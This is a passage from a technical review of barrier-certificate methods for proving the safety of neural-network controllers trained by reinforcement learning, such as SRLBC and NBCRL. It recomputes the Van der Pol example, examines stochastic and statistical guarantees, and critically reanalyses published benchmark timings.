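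Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues had already used barrier certificates to guide reinforcement learning in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, but according to Yang and colleagues, the user supplies B in that method and it stays fixed. SRLBC computes B itself and can change it in every round.

### Training the controller

SRLBC trains with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method for inputs that vary continuously, such as forces. Its actor network is the controller k, and its critic network Q(x, u) estimates the total reward that will follow if the system is in state x and receives input u, with later rewards counting for less. After a step from x to x′ that earns reward r, training moves Q(x, u) towards

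r + ρ · Q(x′, k(x′)), with a discount factor ρ below 1.

Training then changes the actor's weights to increase Q(x, k(x)). DDPG calculates the target value with slowly changing copies of both networks, because a target that shifts with every update can make training unstable.

The training runs start from a regular grid of points in Θ. SRLBC stores each step in a buffer and trains on random samples from it, so a batch contains states from many runs.

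In the first round, the reward is the distance from the current state to the unsafe set Xu. It contains no term for leaving the domain Ψ, so the reward keeps rising as a run moves away from Xu, even if the run is approaching the edge of Ψ.

### The largest safe initial set

Once the controller is trained, SRLBC computes k̃ and μ and searches for B. It does not require B to be nonnegative on Θ itself. Instead it uses a family of sets

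Θ_γ = {x : g(x) ≤ γ},

which have the same centre and shape as Θ and grow with γ. For a disc, g(x) is the squared distance from the centre and γ is the squared radius. The search maximises γ subject to the barrier conditions, with the condition on the initial set replaced by

B(x) − σ(x)(γ − g(x)) is a sum of squares, for some sum of squares σ.

The product of the unknowns σ and γ is the second source of bilinearity, beside λB.

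In the one-neuron example with the Bernstein cubic and μ = 0.45, the sets are Θ_γ = {x : x² ≤ γ}. The function B = γ − x² is a certificate whenever 0.25 ≤ γ < 0.81. The required value is 0.25, so the loop would end in the first round.

Yang and colleagues call the result the maximal safe initial region, but a larger region may exist for the same controller because the multipliers have a fixed low degree and the bilinear solver may stop at a local optimum.

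### Repairing B and changing the reward

If Θ_γ does not contain Θ, B may be negative at some states in Θ. SRLBC looks for a function B̂ of the same form that is nonnegative on Θ and negative on Xu, with coefficients as close as possible to those of B. To make this a finite problem, it places a grid on both sets and requires

- B̂(x) ≥ δ at every grid point in Θ;
- B̂(x) < −δ at every grid point in Xu.

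The sum of squared coefficient changes is convex and quadratic, and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers can solve this quadratic program quickly. The margin δ is meant to cover the states between grid points. Yang and colleagues set it to nηr, where n is the number of state variables, η is the largest absolute value of any partial derivative of B, and r is the grid spacing, for example 0.05.

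This repair is heuristic for two reasons. The value of η comes from the old B, and B̂ may be steeper. The quadratic program also omits the derivative condition, so B̂ may decrease along runs that cross its zero level.

In the next round of training, SRLBC penalises violations of the derivative condition. If a run reaches a state with |B̂(x)| < 0.1 and L_f B̂(x) ≤ 0, it subtracts |L_f B̂(x)| from the reward, or the size of Ψ if that is smaller. Suppose the one-neuron controller were too weak, say k(x) = −0.5 tanh(2x), and B̂ = 0.6 − x². At x = 0.775 the state moves outwards at 0.32, so L_f B̂ ≈ −0.49. The reward without the penalty is 0.125, the distance to the unsafe set. The penalty lowers it to about −0.37, which the controller can avoid by pushing harder towards the origin.

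The penalty depends less on the speed of a crossing than the formula suggests. If B̂ falls at a rate q during a run, the run spends time 0.2/q in the band |B̂| < 0.1. With time steps of length h, that is 0.2/(qh) steps on average, each with a penalty of q, so the total is about 0.2/h for any q, as long as the cap doesn't apply. A fast run can also jump over the band in one step and receive no penalty.

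None of this can lead to a false proof, because B̂ affects only the reward. After retraining, SRLBC computes new k̃, μ and B for the new controller, and the loop ends only if the new Θ_γ contains Θ. A poor repair can waste a round of training, but the proof for the final controller does not depend on how it was trained. The proof still requires a valid μ and an exact check of the solver's answer.

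*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) separates training from proof in the same way, for certificates of stability and performance. It fixes the controller and checks whether a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If the check fails, the largest eigenvalue can serve as a penalty in further training. The paper calls this penalty a heuristic but notes that the guarantee does not depend on the optimiser. The penalty measures the violation of the whole certificate with a single number, whereas SRLBC's penalty acts only at states that a run visits.

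No theorem ensures that the loop makes progress, either. *Learning Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024) notes that in loops of this kind the updated certificate need not be closer to a valid one, so training and verification may alternate forever. Its method trains a neural barrier function first, then adjusts only the last linear layer, using counterexamples from the verifier. This second stage is guaranteed to terminate, but the guarantee does not apply to SRLBC, which changes the controller as well as B. In practice SRLBC stops after a set number of rounds, and Yang and colleagues report that no benchmark needed more than three. Most controllers were already nearly safe after the first round.

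Lv and colleagues try to repair a certificate before they change the controller. They reuse the features the old neural certificate learned and solve a linear program whose constraints apply at the points of a finite grid. SRLBC has no such step and retrains after every failed search. The example below suggests that retraining so soon can be premature.

### Learned certificates in NBCRL

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents NBCRL, a successor to SRLBC from an overlapping group of researchers. NBCRL keeps SRLBC's outer loop and polynomial enclosure of the controller, but replaces the bilinear search with training a second, small neural network as a candidate B, which it checks with sum-of-squares optimisation.

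With B fixed, the check avoids the bilinear problem, as it does for Ren and Zhao's guessed certificates. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) had developed this part earlier for fixed controllers, in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*. Their method solves three feasibility problems with linear matrix inequalities and uses counterexamples to guide the training of B.

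In the example on the front page of the public code, *NBCRL* by mxrush129, the network for B has one hidden layer of ten neurons. Their activation function is labelled "MUL", which suggests multiplication and would make B a quadratic polynomial. A sum-of-squares check needs B to be a polynomial, so tanh neurons would not work. The program allows up to ten rounds of controller training, with at most five iterations of the search for B in each round.

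If no candidate passes, NBCRL adds the failed B to the reward as a penalty. The code passes it directly to the training environment, without an intermediate quadratic program. A failed B might not separate Θ from Xu, and the penalty then applies along a misplaced surface. As in SRLBC, a misplaced penalty affects only training efficiency.

The two tools also differ in what they keep between rounds. NBCRL's code creates the actor, critic and buffer once, before the first round, so later training continues from the earlier weights. SRLBC's printed training algorithm creates new networks and an empty buffer each time, although Yang and colleagues describe later rounds as building on earlier results. The algorithm also takes B as an input and then resets it to "none". This is probably a misprint, because the reset would switch off the penalty in every round.

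Members of the same group have also tried to make the controller easier to verify. *An iterative scheme of hybrid controller synthesis for nonlinear systems* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines a polynomial with a neural network in one controller, using low-degree polynomial fitting and knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. FM 2026's *Research Track* (2026) lists another of the group's methods, which verifies learned certificates with linear programs. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), learning loops with a verifier give stronger assurance but need more computation and become harder to scale as the certificate, the controller or the number of state variables grows.

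### The first round of the Van der Pol example

Yang and colleagues print enough numbers for one example to recompute much of the loop by hand. The system is

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u.

The paper calls its example a Van der Pol system, although the damping here is constant and in Van der Pol's oscillator it depends on x₁. With u = 0 it is the system from Prajna's example with the unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0). The domain Ψ is the square in which x₁ and x₂ lie between −3 and 3. The initial set Θ is the disc of radius 1.1 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set Xu is the disc of radius 1 around (−1, −1). Both discs are more than twice as wide as in Prajna and Jadbabaie's version.

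For the first controller, Yang and colleagues give the polynomial

k̃₀ = 0.0142x₁ + 0.0092x₂ − 0.0205x₁² + 0.0077x₁x₂ + 0.0340x₂² + 0.0246x₁³ + 0.0018x₁²x₂ − 0.0820x₁x₂² + 0.0435x₂³

with the error bound μ = 0.05. PENBMI then returned

B₀ = 11.716 + 22.8064x₁ + 21.5368x₂ − 4.5273x₁² + 13.8084x₁x₂ + 3.0453x₂²

and a safe disc around (1.5, 0) with a squared radius of 0.8132. The required value is 1.1² = 1.21, so the certified disc covers only 67% of the area of Θ. Near the bottom of Θ, at about (1.71, −1.08), B₀ falls to −7.7.

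The derivative condition is easy to check because the input acts only on ẋ₂. At a state where B₀ = 0,

L_f B₀(x, ε) = L_f B₀(x, 0) + (∂B₀/∂x₂) · ε.

This stays positive as long as |ε| is smaller than L_f B₀(x, 0) divided by |∂B₀/∂x₂|. On the part of the zero level inside Ψ, this ratio is smallest near (−0.04, −0.56), where L_f B₀(x, 0) is about 1.87 and ∂B₀/∂x₂ is about 17.6. B₀ therefore passes the derivative test for any error below 0.107, which is more than twice the stated 0.05.

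Of the other two conditions, B₀ only narrowly meets the one on Xu. Its largest value there is about −0.015, at (−0.23, −0.37), where its slope is about 26, so its zero level passes within 0.001 of the unsafe disc. The printed B₀ slightly violates the condition on the certified disc, since it is about −0.04 at (1.594, −0.8968), just inside the disc. Rounding the coefficients for print explains less than 0.001 of this. Reducing the squared radius from 0.8132 to 0.811 removes the violation, so the error has no practical importance, but an exact check of PENBMI's output would have caught it.

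### The repair and the second round

The quadratic program changed B₀ to

B̂₀ = 10.5590 + 22.9401x₁ + 18.2448x₂ − 0.8954x₁² + 14.4971x₁x₂ + 1.1060x₂².

B̂₀ barely separates Θ from Xu. Its smallest value on Θ is zero to three decimals, and its largest value on Xu is about −0.010. With a grid spacing of 0.05, the formula for δ requires a margin of more than 5 at the grid points, which the printed B̂₀ does not have. Yang and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, but it does not affect the final proof because B̂₀ only shapes the reward.

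After retraining, PENBMI found

B₁ = 10.3661 + 22.6569x₁ + 17.7852x₂ − 0.9037x₁² + 14.1832x₁x₂ + 0.9471x₂²

with a squared radius of 1.2201, slightly more than the required 1.21. Most coefficients of B₁ are within 3% of those of B̂₀, so the second search ended close to the function that had guided the training.

The table lists values computed from the printed coefficients. Each tolerated error is the largest |ε| for which the derivative condition holds everywhere on the zero level set inside Ψ.

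| | B₀ | B̂₀ | B₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest value on Θ | −7.7 | 0.000 | 0.18 |
| Largest value on Xu | −0.015 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Tolerated error with k̃₀ | 0.107 | none | 0.020 |
| Tolerated error with u = 0 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

B̂₀ fails with k̃₀ because a second branch of its zero level runs through the lower left corner of Ψ, and the derivative of B̂₀ has the wrong sign on that branch near (−2.1, −2.7). A run from Θ could reach that branch only after crossing the branch that separates Θ from Xu. On the separating branch, B̂₀ tolerates an error of 0.020, which is still less than the stated bound of 0.05.

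Yang and colleagues do not publish the second controller, its polynomial or its error bound, so readers cannot check the derivative condition for B₁ with the controller B₁ is supposed to certify. Checking the condition with other controllers gives two surprising results.

First, B₁ is a valid certificate for u = 0. It is positive on Θ and negative on Xu, and the condition at its zero level holds for any input between −0.08 and 0.08. So the system is already safe without a controller when started anywhere in Θ, in the sense Yang and colleagues use. The example illustrates the loop's steps well, but it gives no evidence that retraining can make an unsafe system safe.

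Second, the first controller is safe from more of Θ than its original certificate proved. With k̃₀ in the loop, B₁ proves safety from all of Θ if the error is at most 0.020. For the stated bound of 0.05, a mixture of the two functions, 0.7B₀ + 0.3B₁, is a valid certificate for the first controller. It tolerates an error of about 0.08 and covers a squared radius of 0.93. The value 0.8132 was therefore not the maximum for quadratic certificates. Either PENBMI stopped at a local optimum, or the multipliers had too low a degree to prove the better certificate. Part of the improvement in the second round may come from the search for B rather than the new controller. Rerunning the search from several starting points before retraining would help to separate these two effects, and would often take less time than retraining.

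### The stated error bound

Both the first certificate and the mixture depend on the claim that the network stays within 0.05 of k̃₀ throughout Ψ. The formula in the same paper cannot give a bound of 0.05 for a polynomial of the printed degree.

At (−3, 0) the polynomial k̃₀ is −0.891, and at (−3, 3) it is 2.810. If the network is within 0.05 of it at both points, the network's output changes by at least 3.701 − 0.1 = 3.601 over a distance of 3. Its Lipschitz constant L is therefore at least 1.2, and closer pairs of points give a higher minimum. On a square with sides of length 6, the a priori bound for L = 1.2 and degree 3 in each variable is 2.9, almost sixty times the stated 0.05. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would require a degree above 10,000 in each variable and evaluating the network at more than 100 million grid points.

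The printed polynomial also does not look like a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable. Such a polynomial has 16 coefficients, but the printed one has no constant and none of the six terms of total degree above 3, such as x₁³x₂³. For a trained network, all seven coefficients would be zero only by coincidence. Any dropped terms would count towards μ, and they can be large on this domain. At a corner of Ψ, |x₁³x₂³| is 729, so a coefficient of 0.00007 contributes about 0.05.

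Yang and colleagues do not explain the value 0.05 or the missing terms. The bound may still be correct, since the a priori formula is so loose. But without the network's weights or another proof of μ, readers can verify the first certificate for the polynomial system with |ε| ≤ 0.05 but not for the network.

### A certified run that leaves the domain

The state (2.4, 0) lies in Θ and also in the smaller disc that B₀ certifies, because its squared distance from (1.5, 0) is 0.81. With k̃₀ as the controller, the run from this state begins with

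ẋ₁ = 0 and ẋ₂ = −2.4 + 4.608 + 0.256 ≈ 2.46.

Both variables then increase, and in a numerical calculation, the state leaves Ψ at about (3, 1.9) after 0.71 units of time. An error of 0.05 is far too small to prevent this, so if the stated bound is correct, the run with the original network also leaves Ψ.

This is consistent with the certificate, which covers the run only until it first leaves Ψ. B₀ is about 40 at the start and grows until that exit, so the run moves away from the zero level and from Xu.

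The reward is even higher for such behaviour. When the state rests at the origin, the stable equilibrium of the uncontrolled system, it is 0.41 from Xu and the reward is 0.41 per step. The reward is 2.5 at (2.4, 0) and 3.9 at the point where the run leaves Ψ. A penalty for leaving the domain would correct the incentive.

It is unclear whether the second controller keeps its runs inside Ψ. To stop the state from accelerating outwards at (2.4, 0), it would have to return an input of about −2.2 or less, and nobody can check that without its weights or polynomial. B₁ doesn't prove that the runs stay inside Ψ either, because it would have to be negative at the boundary point (3, 0), and it is about 70 there.

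## Random disturbances, random controllers and statistical error bounds

The certificates described so far hold for every disturbance within fixed limits, so they involve no probabilities. Other methods give figures such as 95%, which may refer to the noise acting on the system, the random choice of a controller's weights, or the sample of states used to estimate an error bound. Only a figure about the noise is directly a probability that a run stays safe.

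### Noise acting on the system

Normally distributed noise can take any value, however large, so no worst-case certificate can cover it. A stochastic barrier function instead bounds the probability that a run reaches Xu. It applies here to systems that move in discrete steps, from a state xₖ to the next state xₖ₊₁. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a function V that, unlike B, is small on Θ and large on Xu:

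- V(x) ≥ 0 for every x;
- V(x) ≤ p₀ for every x in Θ;
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every x in Xu;
- for every x outside Xu, the expected value of V(xₖ₊₁) given xₖ = x is at most V(x) + β.

Xu includes every state outside the safe region, because the noise can carry the state past any boundary in one step. The probability that a run from Θ reaches Xu within N steps is then at most p₀ + βN.

The proof treats each run as stopped when it first enters Xu, so V stays constant from then on. The expected value of V starts at p₀ or less and rises by at most β per step, so after N steps it is at most p₀ + βN. Let P be the probability that a run enters Xu within N steps. After N steps, V is at least 1 for runs that have entered Xu and at least 0 for all others, so its expected value is at least P. Therefore P ≤ p₀ + βN.

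A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. With β = 0, the values of V along a stopped run form a supermartingale, and the bound p₀ holds for unlimited time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this use of barrier functions to Ville's inequality, a classical result about supermartingales.

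A noisy version of the one-neuron example, with steps of 0.1 units of time, is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 · (xₖ − 2 tanh(2xₖ)) + vₖ,

where vₖ is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Every state with |x| ≥ 0.9 is unsafe. Let V(x) = x²/0.81, which is at most p₀ = 0.25/0.81 ≈ 0.309 on Θ. Without noise, no step increases V. The noise adds 0.05²/0.81 ≈ 0.0031 to its expected value, so β = 0.0031 is enough. Over 100 steps the probability of failure is at most 0.309 + 0.309 ≈ 0.62, which guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.38.

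The fourth power, V(x) = (x/0.9)⁴, has p₀ ≈ 0.095 and β ≈ 0.000056, and raises the guarantee to 0.90. The true probability of failure is still far smaller than the resulting bound of 0.10. To get from 0.5 to 0.9, a run would need about four consecutive noise values of four standard deviations each, all in the same direction. The bound on the failure probability can't fall below p₀, so a tight bound requires V to rise steeply between Θ and Xu, which takes a polynomial of high degree.

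Cao and colleagues note that with normal noise and a bounded safe set, every run eventually leaves the set with probability 1. The guaranteed probability of staying safe for unlimited time is therefore zero, and only a bound for a fixed number of steps is useful. If the noise could never exceed 0.1, or two standard deviations, no run from Θ would ever leave the interval from −0.7 to 0.7, and a worst-case proof would be enough.

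*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents UniQQ, a tool for verifying neural controllers whose sensor readings contain random noise. UniQQ first looks for a certificate that holds for every possible noise value. If that fails, it bounds the probability that the system stays safe indefinitely. If that bound is too low, it bounds the probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps. The certificates are neural networks, and using simulated safety probabilities to guide their training made the bounds up to 47.5% tighter than ordinary training did.

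### Linear bounds on a noisy network

Mazouz and colleagues combine stochastic barriers with sum-of-squares optimisation. Their network predicts the next state of the whole closed loop rather than acting as the controller, and normal noise v represents the prediction error. The method divides the safe region into small pieces and uses alpha-CROWN to compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network in each piece. It then replaces the network's output with an unknown y between these bounds, just as SRLBC replaces the controller's output with k̃(x) + ε. The expected value of V(y + v) is a polynomial in y, because the averages of the powers of v are known constants. V enters the condition linearly, so finding the V that minimises p₀ + βN takes a single SDP and avoids SRLBC's bilinear problem.

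The tests used barriers of degree 4. These are some of the results with linear bounds, each for the finest division tried:

| Model | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Pieces | Guaranteed probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.995 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6.3 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 225 |
| Husky robot | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 171 |
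| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 26 |

For the five-variable robot, every division gave a probability of 0, although Mazouz and colleagues write that they obtained non-trivial probabilities in all case studies. The printed values fit the formula only for a single step (N = 1). For the five-layer pendulum network, β is 0.458, so a second step would reduce the guarantee from 0.492 to 0.034. Even the best pendulum result, with β = 0.005, would fall to about 0.5 after 100 steps.

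Where the guarantee was below 0.95, the method added a corrective input in the pieces where V could rise too much. This reduced β to 10⁻⁶ and brought the guarantee to 0.95 in all but two of the tests with linear bounds. With β this small, the guarantee hardly changes over hundreds of steps. The guarantee is for the learned model and applies to the real robot only if the noise correctly describes the model's errors.

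### Controllers that sample their actions

SRLBC's training algorithm, DDPG, produces a controller that returns one input for each state. Many other reinforcement-learning algorithms produce a random policy, which draws its input from a probability distribution that depends on the state. In soft actor-critic, a common example, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The policy adds normal noise with that standard deviation to the mean and passes the result through tanh to keep the input within limits.

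Engineers often verify only the mean action, which is an ordinary function of the state. Such a proof does not cover a policy that keeps sampling its actions in operation. Suppose the one-neuron controller draws its input from a normal distribution with mean −2 tanh(2x) and standard deviation 0.5, and holds it for 0.1 units of time. Sampling then adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 to the state at each step, which gives the noisy system above. No run from Θ becomes unsafe with the mean action, but every run eventually does with sampled actions, although it will probably take an extremely long time.

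The simplest remedy is to use the mean action after training instead of sampling, so that the proof covers the controller that is deployed. If the policy must remain random, it can reject extreme draws. In the example, rejecting inputs more than 1 away from the mean affects about 5% of draws and limits the noise in the state to 0.1, so no run leaves the interval from −0.7 to 0.7. Otherwise, a stochastic barrier function can bound the probability of failure.

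*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) verifies random policies without reducing them to their mean. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) states that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons, and proposes a method whose computational requirements do not depend on the size of the network.

### Bayesian networks

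Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution gives a different ordinary network. A normal distribution allows weights of any size, so some draws will almost always be unsafe. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes computing a safe weight set W, such that the system is safe as long as the controller's weights stay in W, even if they change during a run.

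The method reverses the order of SRLBC, in which the error bound comes before the certificate. Zeng and colleagues first fit a polynomial p by least squares to the network with the average weights, with no error bound. PENBMI then searches for a certificate B and the largest γ for which B covers every controller within γ of p. Finally, the method checks which networks lie within γ of p.

For this check, it draws up to 5,000 weights from the distribution and puts a small box around each draw. It then bounds the difference from p cell by cell, as ReachNN does, but takes the largest difference over all weights in the box. If the bound is at most γ in every cell, the whole box of weights is safe. W is the union of the boxes that pass. The certificate does not need to be recomputed when W grows.

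Zeng and colleagues compared this with an earlier method on six networks for three control tasks. Their safe sets covered 82% to 99% of the weight distribution, while the earlier method's sets covered at most 45%, and in one case only 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹. The earlier method can give such tiny values because it uses a single box, whose probability is a product over all random weights. On six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables, the new method covered 95% to 98%. The controllers for these systems had only one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

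A coverage of 95% means that a random draw of the controller's weights has a 95% probability of falling in W, where the safety proof applies. The probability that a run is safe is a different quantity, which depends on how the controller uses its draws. If it rejects every draw outside W, the system is certain to be safe, under the usual assumptions. If it draws weights once and keeps them without checking, the proof applies with a probability of 95%, and the remaining 5% of networks may be safe or unsafe. If it draws new weights at every step without checking, the probability that all of them lie in W is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. The controller therefore needs the rejection test, and coverage mainly indicates how often that test will reject a draw.

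### An error bound from random samples

Proving the bound μ with a Lipschitz constant can take too many samples to be practical when there are many state variables. *Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Reinforcement Learning and PAC Approximation* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker, statistical guarantee instead, called probably approximately correct (PAC).

*Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses the same approach and gives the details. It draws K random states from Ψ and solves a linear program for the polynomial p whose largest error e at these states is as small as possible. Let ν be the number of coefficients of p. If

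K ≥ (2/τ) · (ln(1/ρ) + ν + 1),

then with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, the difference |k(x) − p(x)| is at most e except on a share τ of Ψ. The result comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) uses the same formula to test image classifiers.

A cubic in nine variables has 220 coefficients. For τ = 1% and ρ = one in a million, about 47,000 samples are enough. Reducing ρ to one in a trillion adds fewer than 3,000 samples, but reducing τ to 0.1% multiplies the number by ten. The number of state variables affects the number of samples only through ν.

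Zeng and colleagues then replace the network with p and search for a barrier certificate for ẋ = f(x, p(x)), so their safety proof applies to p rather than the network. No approximation error remains, so μ = 0, and a valid certificate proves with certainty that the system is safe under p, even if p fits the network badly. The numbers τ and ρ describe only how closely p imitates the network. In the one-neuron example, the minimax cubic −3.433x + 1.596x³ could replace the network as controller, and B = 0.6 − x² certifies it directly.

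This approach is attractive if the engineer is free to change the controller. It removes the hardest step in SRLBC, and a polynomial takes little computation to evaluate. However, p may earn less reward than the network or fail at the task, and an engineer could not tell this from the barrier certificate.

*Learning-Aided Reach-Avoid Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees for Stochastic Systems* addresses the second problem with a stochastic certificate whose expected value must fall by a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its goal. This bounds the probability of reaching the goal without first entering Xu. The method starts from the mean action of a soft actor-critic policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. On four systems with four to six state variables, the guaranteed probabilities were 95%, 75%, 86% and 64%, and simulation gave 98%, 89%, 91% and 90%. In all four,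 p had degree 1, so reinforcement learning served only to find a linear control law, which control engineers can often design without a neural network. Cao and colleagues point out that such certificates assume a region that no disturbance can make the system leave.

### If the network stays in control

Suppose an engineer keeps the network and uses the sampled e as μ in a barrier proof. The transfer theorem requires the bound to hold at every state where B = 0. These states normally form a surface with zero volume, so the bound could fail on all of them without adding anything to the share of failures that τ permits.

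Volume is also a poor measure of where runs go. In nine dimensions, a box half as wide as Ψ in every direction contains only 0.2% of Ψ's volume. A good controller may keep every run in such a box, and with τ = 1% the error bound could fail throughout it. An error bound that holds for 99% of the states in Ψ therefore does not imply that 99% of runs are safe, or that any run is. The confidence 1 − ρ refers to the one-off draw of the samples and doesn't predict how often the machine will fail.

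A Lipschitz constant can extend the sampled error bound to the states between samples. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that this removes τ from the guarantee and leaves only ρ. Let L̃ be the Lipschitz constant of p. If the error at some state exceeded e by more than (L + L̃)r, it would also exceed e at every state of Ψ within a distance r. This contradicts the sampled guarantee once those states make up more than a share τ of Ψ. In the one-neuron example with the minimax cubic and τ = 1%, r is 0.02, so the amount added to e is (4 + 3.43) · 0.02 ≈ 0.15. About 3,800 random samples are therefore enough for a bound of roughly 0.24, well within the error that B = 0.6 − x² allows.

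With nine variables, the small balls occupy so little of Ψ that τ must be tiny. For sides of length 2 and L = L̃ = 4, an allowance of 0.1 requires more than 10²⁴ samples, even more than the regular grid needs. Sampling whole runs avoids this growth because each sample tests whether a complete run is safe. This bounds the probability that a new run from a randomly drawn starting state fails, but does not guarantee safety from any particular start in Θ.

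## Published results and competing methods

Yang and colleagues tested SRLBC on 12 polynomial systems with two to nine state variables. For comparison, they ran nncontroller, which trains a controller and a barrier function together, on the same computer with a limit of 10,000 seconds per system. SRLBC returned a controller and a certificate for all 12 systems, and nncontroller did so for eight:

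| System | State variables | SRLBC controller (hidden layers × neurons) | SRLBC, seconds | nncontroller, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 55 | 21 |
| C2 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 38 | 8 |
| C3 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 36 | 7 |
| C4 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 39 | 7 |
| C5 | 3 | 5 × 30 | 56 | 32 |
| C6 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 46 | 79 |
| C7 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 41 | 185 |
| C8 | 5 | 5 × 30 | 423 | 2,217 |
| C9 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 383 | none found |
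| C10 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 943 | none found |
| C11 | 7 | 5 × 30 | 1,829 | none found |
| C12 | 9 | 5 × 30 | 6,209 | none found |

### An average that rests on one system

Yang and colleagues report that nncontroller took 3.53 times as long as SRLBC on average across the eight systems that both tools solved. The individual times in their table give a ratio of 3.49, because nncontroller's average is 319 seconds, not the printed 323. More importantly, one system, C8, accounts for 98% of the time SRLBC saved. Without C8, SRLBC averages 44 seconds and nncontroller 48.

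On each of the five systems with two or three variables, nncontroller was 1.7 to 5.6 times as fast as SRLBC. Across all systems, weighted equally, it was 1.4 times as fast by geometric mean.

The trend with dimension is better evidence for SRLBC than the average is. SRLBC was faster than nncontroller on all three systems with four or five variables. For the four larger systems, nncontroller found no solution, although Yang and colleagues tried networks with one to five hidden layers and 10 to 40 neurons per layer.

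SRLBC also solved a 12-variable system, taken from a quadcopter model, on which nncontroller failed. This took 54,314 seconds, or about 15 hours, more than five times nncontroller's time limit on the other systems. Between C8 and this system, SRLBC's running time doubles on average with each added variable. The systems differ in more than their dimension, so this is only a rough guide, but at that rate a 20-variable system would take about five months.

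### nncontroller's own measurements

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) describe nncontroller in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*. The tool samples states from a grid over the domain instead of simulating runs. It penalises violations of the three barrier conditions at each sample and adjusts both networks until the total penalty is zero. An SMT solver, iSAT3, then searches the whole domain for a violation. If the check fails, the tool trains the networks further with larger safety margins at the samples.

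The check's running time rises sharply with the number of variables. iSAT3 took 5 to 15 seconds for three systems with two variables, but 1,345 and 6,071 seconds for two systems with three. The controllers in these tests had a single hidden layer of five neurons, far fewer than the 80 to 150 in SRLBC's benchmark table.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 32 seconds in SRLBC's table for C5, a three-variable system from the same paper. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, training alone took 766 and 891 seconds on average for the three-variable systems. Yang and colleagues may have changed the initial and unsafe sets, or they may have excluded the formal check from the reported time. If they excluded it, the table understates nncontroller's running time, but it also compares two tools without a final check.

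Training times also vary a lot between runs. On one three-variable system, five runs of nncontroller took between 241 and 2,522 seconds, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the samples. SRLBC's table gives one time per system for each tool, so a twofold or threefold difference on a single system is weak evidence that one tool is faster.

The nncontroller paper also describes a controller that is safe but performs poorly. It steers a car along a line and has a valid certificate that the car stays within 5 units of the line. In simulation the car stayed within that limit but settled far from the line, so Zhao and colleagues had to add further penalties to training to bring it back.

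### The missing degree and error bound

SRLBC's table lists the degree of B for every system but omits the degree of k̃ and the error bound μ. Whether a proof about the polynomial system applies to the network depends on these two numbers, which are hardest to keep small in high dimensions.

For C12, even the smallest full Bernstein polynomial could require more memory than the test computer had. With degree 1 in each of nine variables, it contains the product x₁x₂ · · · x₉, which has degree 9. B is quadratic, so the derivative condition has degree 10 if the input enters linearly with a constant factor. Matching coefficients then gives 184,756 equations, and a dense matrix with one row per equation takes about 270 gigabytes, while the test computer had 16. The solver could have saved memory by exploiting the many missing monomials, but more probably the polynomial had a low total degree,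 like the one printed for the Van der Pol example. In that case, μ must account for the dropped terms.

The a priori error bound would also be useless at this degree. With every dⱼ equal to 1 it becomes

μ = (L/2) · √(Σ wⱼ²),

which is L times half the diagonal of the box. The constant polynomial that equals the network's value at the centre of the box has exactly the same bound, so the formula gives no credit for the shape of k̃.

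Sampling does not help much either. In nine variables, a grid of a billion cells has only ten cells along each side. On a box with sides of length 2, the allowance for the gaps between samples is 0.6 · L, before adding the measured error. For L = 4 that is 2.4, which is more than the full strength of the one-neuron controller.

The certificate for C12 may still be valid, because the true error may be small, but the published numbers are not enough to tell. The same is true of the 12-variable system. The table also doesn't show which systems are already safe with u = 0, as the Van der Pol example is. A column for the uncontrolled system would show how much of the safety comes from training.

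### NBCRL

Zhao and colleagues report results for NBCRL, the 2025 successor that learns B as a small network, on systems with up to 12 variables. SRLBC reached the same maximum four years earlier, so any progress must be in speed or reliability rather than dimension.

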